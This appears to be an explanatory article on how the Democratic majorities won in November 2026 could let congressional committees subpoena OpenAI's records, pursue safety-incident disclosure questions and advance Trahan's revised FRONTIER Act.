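The elections of November 2026 changed that. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will chair the committees of both chambers from January 2027. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that they would have to "plant new forests" to print all their planned subpoenas.

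The difference is largest in the House, where most committee chairs have recently been able to issue subpoenas without a vote. A chair who took up Casar's letter could order OpenAI to produce the logs. In the Senate, a Democratic majority on a committee can usually approve a subpoena over Republican objections. A committee investigation would also remove most of the doubt about whether a false written answer was a crime.

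A party that wins a Senate majority may not use it to pursue these questions. Democrats already controlled the Senate in July 2024, but Schatz and his colleagues wrote as individual senators and did not open a committee inquiry. Grassley then chaired the Judiciary Committee for two years, with no public sign that he subpoenaed the agreements he had requested in 2024. Grassley, who pursued the agreements most persistently, will lose the chair in January and will again need Democratic help to compel OpenAI to hand them over.

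Other signatories will gain influence. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC, and would normally become its chair. The committee could ask what the SEC did with the 2024 complaint. It could also seek the conflict-of-interest policy that she and Trahan requested, if it tied the request to investor protection. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI. Politico reported that her new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Her Republican partner, Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

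Democrats say they plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but they have not agreed on who should do it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming chairs were lobbying to keep the subject for themselves. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls for the Senate to work in public this time. It blames the nine private forums that Schumer organised in 2023 for part of the Senate's failure to pass AI laws. Senate Democrats have just re-elected Schumer as leader.

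OpenAI could also refuse to comply with a subpoena. If the House then voted to hold it in criminal contempt, President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and his administration has preferred to let AI companies police themselves. Democrats could bring a civil suit instead, but that might take years. They would still be in a stronger position than the senators were in 2024, when OpenAI could simply leave a question unanswered, because it would have to give a judge legal reasons for withholding a document.
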